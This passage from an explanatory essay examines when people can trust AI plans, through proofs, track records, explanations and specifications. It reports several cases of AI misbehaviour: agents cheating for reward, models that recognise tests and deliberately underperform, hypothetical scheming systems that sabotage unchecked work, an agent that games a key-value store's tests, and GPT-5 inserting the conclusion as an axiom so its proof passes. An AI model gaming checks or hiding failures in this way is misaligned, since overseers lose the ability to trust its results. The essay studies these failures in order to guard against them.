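The agent also misses strategies that are excellent for reasons nobody can see in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a system trained with MONA could learn such a move.

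Rejecting a brilliant move in Go because people don't understand it is a real loss, since the rules settle who has won. A baffling step in a hospital schedule may be brilliant too, but it may exploit something the score leaves out. In the camera task, an agent that could plan further ahead tended to perform better but was also more likely to cheat. Even quite inaccurate approval could produce good behaviour, although the agent then had to plan further ahead to perform well.

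Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, since those systems could do only limited harm. They intended it for much more capable systems and for cases where people cannot tolerate even rare, disguised failures.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. The agent can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is useful. The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they give little idea of what a hospital would lose by using MONA for a month's schedule. But they show that developers can make foreseeability a condition of training, and that the resulting agent may do the real task better.

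### The right to an explanation

Suppose the hospital moves a patient's hip operation from the 3rd to the 24th, which is still within her deadline. She asks why. The hospital can prove that the schedule meets every constraint, but it could prove the same of a schedule that postponed someone else.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations from hierarchical institutions they did not choose to join. The right protects what Vredenburgh calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt to their rules. People can't do either without some idea of how the institution decides. The institution therefore owes them causal explanations of how its rules led to a decision and normative explanations of what justifies those rules.

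The hospital might tell the patient that when an urgent case needs the theatre, it postpones operations that can safely wait, and that hers can wait according to her notes. She can then point out that the notes are out of date, or object that the rule gives too little weight to pain. She doesn't need to know how the planner arranged everyone else's operations.

Vredenburgh considers the burden of giving such explanations tolerable, but *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to one, even when an institution has made a specific decision about them. The burden may also be greater than it looks. A rule that the hospital fixes in advance is easy to state and check. But if the hospital lets a system discover which patients gain most from early surgery, the most accurate predictions may not follow any simple rule. The hospital might then have to accept worse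 predictions to give explanations that patients can verify, and some patients would have worse results.

This burden is a reason to limit the right, but the patient still has an interest in correcting her notes. A verified guarantee can't protect that interest, because the proof assumes the notes are correct.

### Deferring on a moral question

The schedule also settles moral questions, such as whether a parent of small children should go ahead of an older patient in more pain. If the system puts the parent first and the manager agrees only because the system is usually right, the manager is relying on what philosophers call *moral testimony*.

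Hills (2013) holds in *Moral Testimony* that people can learn in this way that a decision is right, but that they usually don't gain moral understanding, which Hills describes as a set of abilities. To have it, the manager would have to be able to follow someone else's explanation of why the parent goes first, and to explain it in their own words. They would also have to be able to reach the verdict from the reasons, and to give the reasons when they know the verdict, both here and in a similar case, such as that of a patient who looks after a disabled brother.

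Someone with these abilities can judge new cases. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because somebody said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but Hills thinks the action lacks moral worth.

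Other philosophers are less troubled by deference. In Hills's account of the debate, Markovits argues that a doctor's recommendation is itself a good reason to take a medicine, so a patient who follows it acts for the right reason. Karen Jones describes a man who is committed to avoiding sexism but bad at recognising it, and says he should believe the women who point it out. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge at best, but argues that deference can fall short of an ideal without being bad. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, people can even gain understanding from others if they cooperate with them rather than only defer. A system that answered the manager's questions might therefore help more than one that only gave verdicts.

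Hills, too, concludes that deference is less than ideal but sometimes acceptable, and that some people would do better to follow good advice. The argument therefore doesn't show that the manager acts wrongly. It also applies only to the moral part of the schedule, since nobody needs moral understanding of why two operations share a theatre. But a proof that the schedule follows its priorities can't show that the priorities are fair, so the people who set them should be able to defend them.

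### What European law requires

European Union law already gives people some rights to explanations, through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. It requires different things of different people.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | People about whom an organisation makes automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved, and about the significance and expected consequences |
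| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | Limits on when such decisions are lawful, and safeguards that generally include human review and a chance to contest the result |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People who oversee a high-risk AI system | A system they can monitor, interpret, override and stop, with a proper understanding of its relevant abilities and limits |
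| AI Act, Article 86 | People whom certain decisions based on high-risk AI affect badly | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

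The Court added that giving someone a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be enough. It suggested that an organisation might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A hospital that sent a patient a machine-checkable proof would probably not satisfy this ruling.

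Article 86 is also about a particular decision. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act but excludes critical infrastructure (point 2). This includes water supply, so people living below a dam could not use Article 86 to find out why its operators released water. Article 14 concerns what overseers can understand about the system. An overseer could know that the hospital's planner ignores blood supplies, which would be very useful, without knowing why one patient's operation is on the 24th.

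The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

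Article 86 is in a different chapter. Before the amendments, its starting date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, says the amendments leave unchanged any dates they don't specifically address, so Article 86 appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. It is therefore unclear how much use anyone can make of Article 86 before December 2027.

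None of these provisions requires anyone to understand the whole system or the full rationale of a plan.

### Surgeons, pilots and officials

Patients let surgeons operate and passengers let pilots fly without understanding their reasons. If this is acceptable, it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI system.

The comparison works for the patients and passengers. But the surgeon normally knows the reason for each step of the operation, and other surgeons can question it. The surgeon can also lose their licence. With an AI system's plan, there may be nobody who knows the reasons. So the comparison shows that people can leave the understanding to someone else, but not that nobody needs to understand.

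Long experience can sometimes take the place of understanding. De Millo and colleagues, despite their doubts about unread proofs, describe how programmers used an algorithm called Reverse Cuthill–McKee for years because it worked far better than the original version, although nobody had yet proved that it was better. They also say that engineers have always had to do things they don't fully understand. A hospital that has run hundreds of similar schedules could reasonably rely on that record together with a proof, but it would have less reason to do so for a schedule unlike any it had tried.

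Another reply is that officials can answer for the constraints they approved. We can fairly expect the manager to explain why nobody included the blood supply, who checked the list and why the hospital trusted the planner. Ciliberto and colleagues propose making a named party responsible for an assumption, which would help here because the supplier of the world model could not then leave the hospital to answer for every failure.

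But constraints often leave important choices open. Suppose five equally urgent patients are waiting for five places, all within their deadlines. All 120 possible orders pass the check. If the manager explains the deadlines, the patient in fifth place still won't know why the other four went first.

The hospital could close this gap by adding a rule that whoever has waited longest goes first. The manager could defend that rule in public, and the checker could confirm that the schedule follows it. The patient would then have a reason and some assurance that it was the real one. This works only if the hospital is willing to choose by a rule it can state and to give up any benefit from an order that is harder to explain.

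### When the true explanation is too long

Some plans have no short explanation. The patient's operation may have moved because an anaesthetist went on leave, which moved another patient, who needed a different bed, and so on through hundreds of bookings. Nobody could follow the full explanation, and a summary might leave out what mattered. As the loan experiment showed, a summary can also sound reasonable while hiding the real basis for a decision.

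The patient can still ask what would have allowed her to keep the 3rd. Staff could change one fact at a time, rerun the planner and tell her, for example, that she would have kept the date if her notes had recorded severe pain. The Court of Justice suggested something close to this. An independent reviewer could confirm the answer by repeating the run. The answer is incomplete, because many changes might have kept her date and the hospital chooses which to mention, but it may be enough for her to correct a mistake or challenge a priority.

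A single comparison is less useful to the manager, who needs to judge the whole schedule. If the schedule is large enough, nobody can keep all the reasons for it in mind, and a rule that someone must understand every step would prevent the hospital from using even a very good one. The manager can instead ask about the parts that look odd, such as four long operations on one Friday, and show the answers to people who know the wards, which is enough to give the nurse a chance to think of the blood. The hospital would also owe patients reasons for decisions about them, and whoever set the priorities would have to be able to defend them. The hospital could do all this with a schedule that no one person fully understands.

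## The case that the right ground depends on the decision

A long record of good schedules gives a hospital more reason to trust its planner in an ordinary month than in the first month of an epidemic. Some philosophers and engineers therefore look for grounds for delegating that vary with the kind of decision and the available evidence.

### Trusting a process that is usually right

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow.

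Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this view to computer simulations. They call a process *opaque* to anyone who cannot see and check all the steps that justify its result. A person with access to every step may still be unable to check them all because there are too many. By this definition, a machine-checked proof with millions of steps is also opaque, so people who accept one are already trusting a process.

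Simple reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek also want scientists to have reasons to believe it is reliable, and describe four sources of such reasons. Scientists can test the program by verifying that it solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. They can also check whether models built on different assumptions agree, look at how well the same techniques have worked before, and ask experts whether the assumptions are sound.

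Durán and Formanek illustrate agreement between models with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional model put the share of people affected 5 to 10 percent higher. Durán and Formanek take this agreement as good reason to believe the predicted timing. It would be a weaker reason if both models shared a mistake, which is possible because they started from the same initial conditions.

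How much each source counts depends on the field. Comparison with measurements is usually stronger evidence than expert opinion, but climate scientists must rely more on experts because data are scarce. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source counts. They also accept that people need a reason to trust each source, and say they cannot tell where this chain of reasons ends.

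In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the approach to machine learning and counts formal methods among the signs of a reliable algorithm. On this view, a proof is one reason for trust among several. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing "defeasible reasons" to act, which new information can overturn.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

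Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. One argument in medical ethics, based on such cases, is that doctors should judge AI systems by their tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain their results.

Supporters of this view also point out that convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false, so a surgeon could understand the reason for the operation perfectly and still harm the patient. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed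 more cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group.

But an accurate prediction can mislead people who use it to answer a different question. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered these patients. Supporters of the argument reply that hospitals should use each system only for the exact task it was tested on. The researchers instead chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

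Some supporters call a general preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems miss more disease. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this preference matters to designers. An accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it, just as the F-16's ground-collision system protects only pilots who leave it on.

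### Where a track record runs out

A track record is evidence only about similar cases. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a technique with a history of success in one field may be unreliable in another. Even for similar cases, the record has to be long. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, calculates that 299 error-free cases are needed to establish, with 95 percent confidence, that a system's error rate is at most 1 percent. With fewer cases, a system that gets 1 percent wrong would have more than a 5 percent chance of making no errors. Establishing an error rate of at most 0.1 percent takes 2,995 error-free cases.

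A hospital that makes one schedule a month would need almost 25 years to collect 299 cases and almost 250 years to collect 2,995. The cases must also be independent and come from the same version of the system, so the count starts again if the developer replaces the model. A planner that fails only during epidemics could easily produce 299 good schedules before the first epidemic.

A record is also weak evidence if the system can tell when people are testing it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites experiments in which language models recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them.

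A reliabilist can reply that a record is only one source of trust. A proof needs no past cases, and people can test a system on simulated epidemics. Experts facing an unprecedented case have no record either, so the system should be compared with them. These are good replies, but they lead the reliabilist to trust a proof for one decision and an expert's understanding for another.

### Checking the output or the process

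Carlsmith asks in *Can we safely automate alignment research* how people could trust AI systems to do alignment research, which aims to make more powerful AI systems safe. People can evaluate the output, such as a research paper, or the process that produced it, such as the AI system and its training. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can check what it says or find out who wrote it. Most evaluation combines the two, and people have to rely more on the process when the output is hard to check. A certificate lets people check the output regardless of who produced it, while a track record is evidence about the process.

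Carlsmith evaluates a process by asking how it will *generalise*, meaning whether a system that does well on work people can check will do as well on work they can't. People can check some research by seeing whether a number improves, and other research by experiment or mathematical proof. They can evaluate what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall safety strategy, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record in the experimental sciences and a fairly weak one in conceptual research.

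The proposal is to start with work that people can check and extend trust from there. Developers would first automate experimental research. They would then use the automated researchers to run many experiments on methods of evaluation, such as using AI to help people find errors or examining what happens inside a model. If these methods worked well, developers could use them to evaluate conceptual research. A hospital could do something similar on a small scale by letting a planner fill cancelled places and comparing its choices with what staff would have done before letting it plan a whole month.

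A *scheming* system, meaning one that pursues a hidden objective, could do honest work wherever people checked it and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith therefore considers it especially important to detect and prevent scheming.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such a plan could fail even without scheming. In the version they criticise, developers confirm that their AI researchers are not scheming, use them to build the case that each new generation is safe, and hand over the research once AI does every relevant task better than people. But many of these tasks have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic mistakes when judging them. The errors could go unnoticed, and a convincing safety assessment could be catastrophically wrong.

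This is a serious objection to the later stages of Carlsmith's plan. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the early stages need no major conceptual advance, but agrees that someone would still have to combine many experimental results into one judgement about risk. No experiment could settle whether they had combined the results correctly.

### Approving rules in advance

An organisation that delegates hundreds of decisions a day cannot investigate its AI system before each one. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that the organisation approve in advance a set of actions an AI agent may take alone, which they call a *delegation envelope*. The organisation asks four questions to decide whether an action is inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb illustrate these questions with an agent that has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved.

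| Question | Rules in the example |
|---|---|
| What is the agent asked to do? | Get the traveller there before the meeting, in the same cabin unless someone approves a change |
| On what evidence? | The current travel policy and booking, and flight availability less than 15 minutes old |
| By what method? | Check the policy, compare fares, hold a fare if allowed, and release it if approval doesn't come |
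| On whose authority? | The agent's own for domestic trips in the same cabin with a fare increase of at most 200; otherwise a person's |

Inside this envelope the agent may hold a fare and draft a message, but it needs approval to buy the ticket.

Because an agent can rarely be certain that an action follows every rule, Armesto and Kolb also define an envelope that uses probabilities. The agent may take action *a* only if

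Pr(*a* meets all four sets of rules) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Suppose an agent is 98 percent sure about each set of rules, and the four are independent. It is then about 92 percent sure that the action meets them all. If the threshold were 90 percent for holding a fare and 99 percent for buying a ticket, it could hold the fare but would have to ask before buying.

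The envelope also needs rules about sequences, since actions that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. A company might allow an employee to draft payments and to approve them, but never to approve a payment they drafted.

Armesto and Kolb suggest ways to test their framework but report no experiments, and they have not yet shown that it prevents any bad decisions. Both are executives of a company that develops such systems. The threshold is also only as good as the agent's probabilities, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An overconfident agent would place too many actions inside its envelope. Armesto and Kolb also acknowledge that an organisation with harmful rules can authorise harmful actions.

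*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI agents, warns that pressure for more output tends to make organisations delegate more and more. It therefore requires teams to record what they have delegated and why, and to make it easy to give a task back to a person.

### Sorting engineering tasks

Tan's framework sorts the tasks in a safety-critical engineering project into five types, one of which has two forms.

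| Type | What AI does | What has to happen before engineers use the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Produces the result | A sound checker accepts it against an approved specification |
| B | Produces the result | It passes a statistical test calibrated on many similar cases |
| C (adjudicate) | Drafts the result | An authorised person accepts it |
| C (assist) | Gives advice | An authorised person produces the result |
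| D | Nothing | An established tool produces the result |
| E | Nothing | The task is done without AI, usually by people |

An engineer first asks whether AI should take part at all. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing useful, the task is type D. If AI can't help or isn't allowed to, it is type E. If AI may only advise, an authorised person has to produce the result. If AI may produce the result, the task is type A when a sound checker exists and type B when only a calibrated test exists. If neither exists, a person must accept or reject AI's draft. A checker that nobody has written yet doesn't count.

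The letters label different kinds of guarantee and do not rank them. Type A guarantees that each accepted result meets the specification, while type B limits the error rate across many results. Type C guarantees that someone with authority made the decision, but that person may still be wrong.

Tan tried the framework on the 17 tasks in a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. One task was type A, six were type D and ten were type C. In the type A task, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that produced the part's geometry, which passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Established tools then calculated the stresses. The main stress figure was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469, but it had been only 182.6 on a coarser grid. Tan had decided in advance that a figure that changed by more than 5 percent was not settled enough to use, so the result could not pass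 under the rules and the question went to human judgement.

The approved rule excluded misleading values near the clamp at one end of the part. Nobody had foreseen a similar problem at the other end, where the load was applied. Setting the rule in advance made the problem visible, because Tan could not adjust it after seeing the result. The study is a single case in which Tan made all the human judgements, so it shows that engineers can use the framework but not that it leads to safer wings.

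Tan also works out when an automated check does better than the process it replaces. Suppose it accepts a share *p* of AI's results, and that people handle the rest as well as they did before. The share of all results that meet the real requirement then changes by at least

*p*(*q* − η − γ).

Here *q* is the old process's error rate on the accepted cases, η is the share of accepted results that break the specification, and γ is the share that meet the specification but not the requirement behind it. With a sound checker, η is zero and the formula gives the exact change in the share of good results. If the checker accepts 80 percent of results, *q* is 5 percent, and γ is 2 percent, that share rises by 0.8 × (5 − 2) = 2.4 percentage points. If γ is 8 percent instead, it falls by 2.4 points.

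By this measure, a verified guarantee is an improvement whenever the specification gap causes fewer errors than people would have made on the same cases. Those cases may be easy ones that people rarely get wrong. The measure also applies only to decisions that recur, because a decision made once has no error rate to compare.

### A flight command, a rota and a pension reform

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how people should delegate it, including how easily they can verify the result and undo its effects. Five features matter most when choosing whether to rely on a guarantee or on understanding. The more completely people can specify what they want, the more a proof can cover. If they can reverse a decision, they can accept weaker evidence and learn from mistakes. They need stronger evidence when the stakes are higher, a track record is less useful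 when the task is new, and a short deadline may rule out human review.

| | Flight-control command | Hospital rota | National pension reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people specify what they want? | Largely, for safe flight | Partly | Only a small part |
| Can they reverse it? | Yes, while recovery is still possible | Usually, until the shift starts | On paper, but not its effects on people's lives |
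| What is at stake? | The lives of those on board | Patient care and staff welfare | The incomes of a whole population |
| Has it happened before? | Constantly | Every month | Not in this form |
| How long is there to decide? | A fraction of a second | Days | Months or years |

Nobody can review a flight-control command that has to take effect within a fraction of a second. Engineers can instead prove beforehand that a backup controller keeps the aircraft within its limits, and let the main controller be as hard to understand as the advice table in ACAS X. But the engineers who decide whether to install that controller on an airliner have years to study the design, and they need to understand the world model, the backup and the conditions in which either could fail.

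A checker can confirm that a hospital rota gives every nurse enough rest and every shift enough staff. It can't check whether the rota is fair to a nurse who has worked the last three Christmases unless someone has written a rule about that. Under Tan's framework, the hospital could use the checker for the hours and have a manager judge fairness. Tan warns that if reviewers look only at what the checker leaves out, nobody may notice a problem that belongs to neither part. For example, every nurse on a ward one night might be newly qualified. The manager should therefore read the whole rota, which is short. As the hospital gains experience, it could let the system make small changes alone, such as swapping two willing nurses of the same grade.

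The pension reform is the hardest to settle by proof. Suppose a country pays pensions from the contributions of current workers. The budget balances when the contribution rate equals the pension, as a share of the average wage, divided by the number of workers per pensioner. If the pension is half the average wage and there are three workers per pensioner, the rate is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 16.7 percent. If the number of workers per pensioner falls to two, the government can raise the rate to 25 percent, cut the pension to a third of the average wage, or raise the pension age until there are three workers per pensioner again.

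A proof could show that a pension system stays solvent for every birth rate in a stated range. But a checker would accept three different reforms, one that costs workers more, one that costs pensioners more and one that makes people retire later. If a later parliament repealed the reform, it couldn't give a 70-year-old back the years in which they might have saved more. No long record of similar reforms exists, and the people making the decision have time to study the options. They should therefore understand why the AI system recommended a later pension age over higher contributions, and be able to defend that choice to people who will have to work longer.

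Sorting decisions this way takes judgement too. Tan acknowledges that engineers who divide the same project differently may assign its tasks to different types. A decision can change type without anyone noticing. When an epidemic begins, the rota may still look like last month's, but half the staff may be ill and the planner's past record at the hospital may no longer be a good guide. Tan requires a new assessment when the cases change, but a manager short of time has a motive to treat the month as routine.

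## Whether the thing proved is the thing wanted

However people sort their decisions, they have to estimate how often a plan will pass its check and still be bad. As Tan's formula showed, an automated check can do harm if too many accepted results meet the specification but not the requirement behind it. Such results come from a specification gap, a model gap or both.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that involved both gaps. Someone asked an AI agent to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data under a name and returns it on request. The agent produced a version that was six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the new version recalculated each value on request instead of storing it. There was a specification gap because nobody had written down that the program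 must store whatever its users supply. The test data was also more predictable than real users' data, which was a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a machine-checked proof would have closed neither gap, because it could only have shown that the program met the written requirements in the test environment.

### Why a list of constraints is incomplete

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each side receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely manage to write one. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, can leave out part of what the two sides mean. They probably don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has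 destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

People drafting a contract may not think of a situation. They may also leave it out because they think a clause would take too much work or that no court could establish whether the situation had occurred, or leave a point open because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons when engineers write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour. They conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

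The reservoir's operators could leave things out of their specification for the same reasons. They might never think of the footpath. They might think of the fish downstream but be unable to say in a formal language what harms them, or have no instrument to measure it.

Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, knowing that breaking it could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if that is the shortest route.

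A general rule against disturbing things would not solve this, since the robot's job is to move boxes. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore expect that AI systems will have to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does.

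A system built on a language model may well contain enough information about vases to avoid one. But a checker tests only what is in the specification, so a certificate gives no assurance that the system will use that information.

### What an optimiser does with an omission

An omission matters more when a planner searches hard for the best plan. Suppose the reservoir's operators want to earn as much as possible from electricity, and each unit released earns 30 euros on day one, 50 on day two and 40 on day three. The planner then has to choose releases *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃, none of them negative, that maximise

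30*r*₁ + 50*r*₂ + 40*r*₃.

As before, the limits on the reservoir's level require *r*₁ ≤ 45, *r*₁ + *r*₂ ≤ 50, and a three-day total between 5 and 55. Suppose also that the footpath floods whenever the operators release more than 20 units in a day, and that nobody has written this down.

| Plan | Releases on days 1, 2 and 3 | Income (euros) | Largest daily release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan under the written constraints | 0, 50, 5 | 2,700 | 50 |
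| Best plan that keeps the path dry | 15, 20, 20 | 2,250 | 20 |

If releases are whole numbers, 29,911 plans satisfy the written constraints, and 9,191 of them keep the path dry. A planner that picked one at random would keep the path dry about 31 percent of the time. The optimiser never does, because it earns more by moving water to day two. It limits that day's release to 50 only because a larger release could take the level below 20 if both days were dry. If the reservoir started with 80 units instead of 60, the best plan would release 70 on day two.

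In the same way, a planner that can improve its score by changing a quantity nobody has limited will keep changing it until it reaches some other limit or the score stops improving. This requires no ill will towards walkers.

Adding a rough substitute for the missing constraint may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against it (Goodhart's law). A specification that is accurate enough for a weak planner may therefore be too inaccurate for a strong one.

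Another remedy is to ask for less. Economists have shown that strongly rewarding people for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of teachers, who may do better on a fixed salary than on one tied to test scores, because they have less reason to neglect creative problem-solving. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that nothing is left to optimise. If the operators asked for an income of at least 2,000 euros, the plan 15, 20, 20 would be good enough. The plan that floods the path would also qualify, but the specification would no longer favour it.

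### How often translations are faithful

People usually say what they want in ordinary language, which a person or program must then translate into a specification. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models do this for PDDL, the planning language that the VAL validator reads. Each task described a starting situation and a goal in English, and the model had to write both in PDDL. The tasks came from three simple settings: stacking blocks, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and robots that paint floor tiles.

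Zuo and colleagues could not just compare the text of PDDL files, because many different files can describe the same problem. Their program turns each file into a graph of objects and the facts that connect them. It adds any facts that must hold whenever the goal is reached, then tests whether the two graphs match once the objects are lined up. They proved that, for these settings, the test accepts a file exactly when it describes the right problem.

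Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent were valid PDDL and 94.4 percent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 percent described the right problem. In roughly seven cases out of ten, a planner could have found a plan for the wrong problem, and a validator could have accepted it. For example, a crew might ask for two hatches to be opened and get a valid plan that opens only one.

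Dantas and colleagues put correct translations on this benchmark at 24.8 to 34.2 percent and call specification the bottleneck in verifying AI agents. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often the best current models make such mistakes. But they do show that a successful check reveals little about whether the translation is correct. The task was also easier than writing a whole specification and world model, because the comparison took the description of each action as given.

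A system that writes both a formal statement and its proof could also get a proof accepted by changing the statement. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to write the premises as axioms in the proof assistant Lean, then prove the conclusion or its opposite. They defined *formalisation gaming* as a mistranslation that lets a proof succeed when a faithful translation would not.

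Tests in which a model wrote both the axioms and the proof found no evidence of systematic gaming. In some runs the model was told which answer to prove, even if it was wrong, and in others the prompt added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported that they had failed. Across these tests, 124 proofs reached a wrong answer, but an AI judge classed 95 of them as faithful translations. The share classed as unfaithful was higher with the hint (35 percent, or 17 proofs) than without it (16 percent, or 12 proofs), though these counts are small.

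The results were less reassuring when Kim and colleagues fixed the axioms first and asked for the proof separately. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, often after earlier attempts had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can detect this by comparing the two sets of axioms. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the fixed axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start, which is much harder to detect. In one problem it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and the AI judge missed the change. Kim and colleagues therefore warn that they may have missed other mistranslations.

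The study supports having the Airlock, not the agent, write the statement to be proved, as the travel contract does. This precaution doesn't help if the original contract was mistranslated.

### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

Even with a perfect specification, a gap remains between the model and the physical machine. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea of proving a program correct confuses algorithms with running programs. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and no theorem can guarantee what a physical object will do. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

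Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who builds proof assistants, replies to Fetzer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). Programmers work with a simplified picture of their machine. They usually assume that the compiler and operating system work correctly, and don't plan for overheating or melted components. People who verify a secure system typically assume that nobody can break its encryption. Paulson accepts that someone has to deal with every such assumption, but says this doesn't always require a proof. For example, an engineer can deal with overheating by fitting a fan and a temperature sensor.

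Fetzer is right that a proof cannot settle what a machine will do. A verified guarantee is consistent with this, because it holds only if the world model is right. Someone relying on a guarantee needs to know which assumptions fail in practice, and how often.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a program duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and caused other faults. They found 16 bugs.

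| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before the new data was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost both |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault in the tools could make them accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications and test conditions | 2 | A server that could carry out the same request twice still passed |
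| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The 11 bugs in the connecting code are model gaps. The proofs assumed, for example, that a message would arrive whole or that the disk would finish writing, but the code did not ensure this. Nine of these bugs could make servers crash or stop responding. One crash happened inside code generated from a verified program. When one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of a certain kind of memory. The proof was still valid, but it did not cover memory use.

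One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's program correctly ignored the second copy, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to remove the feature, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

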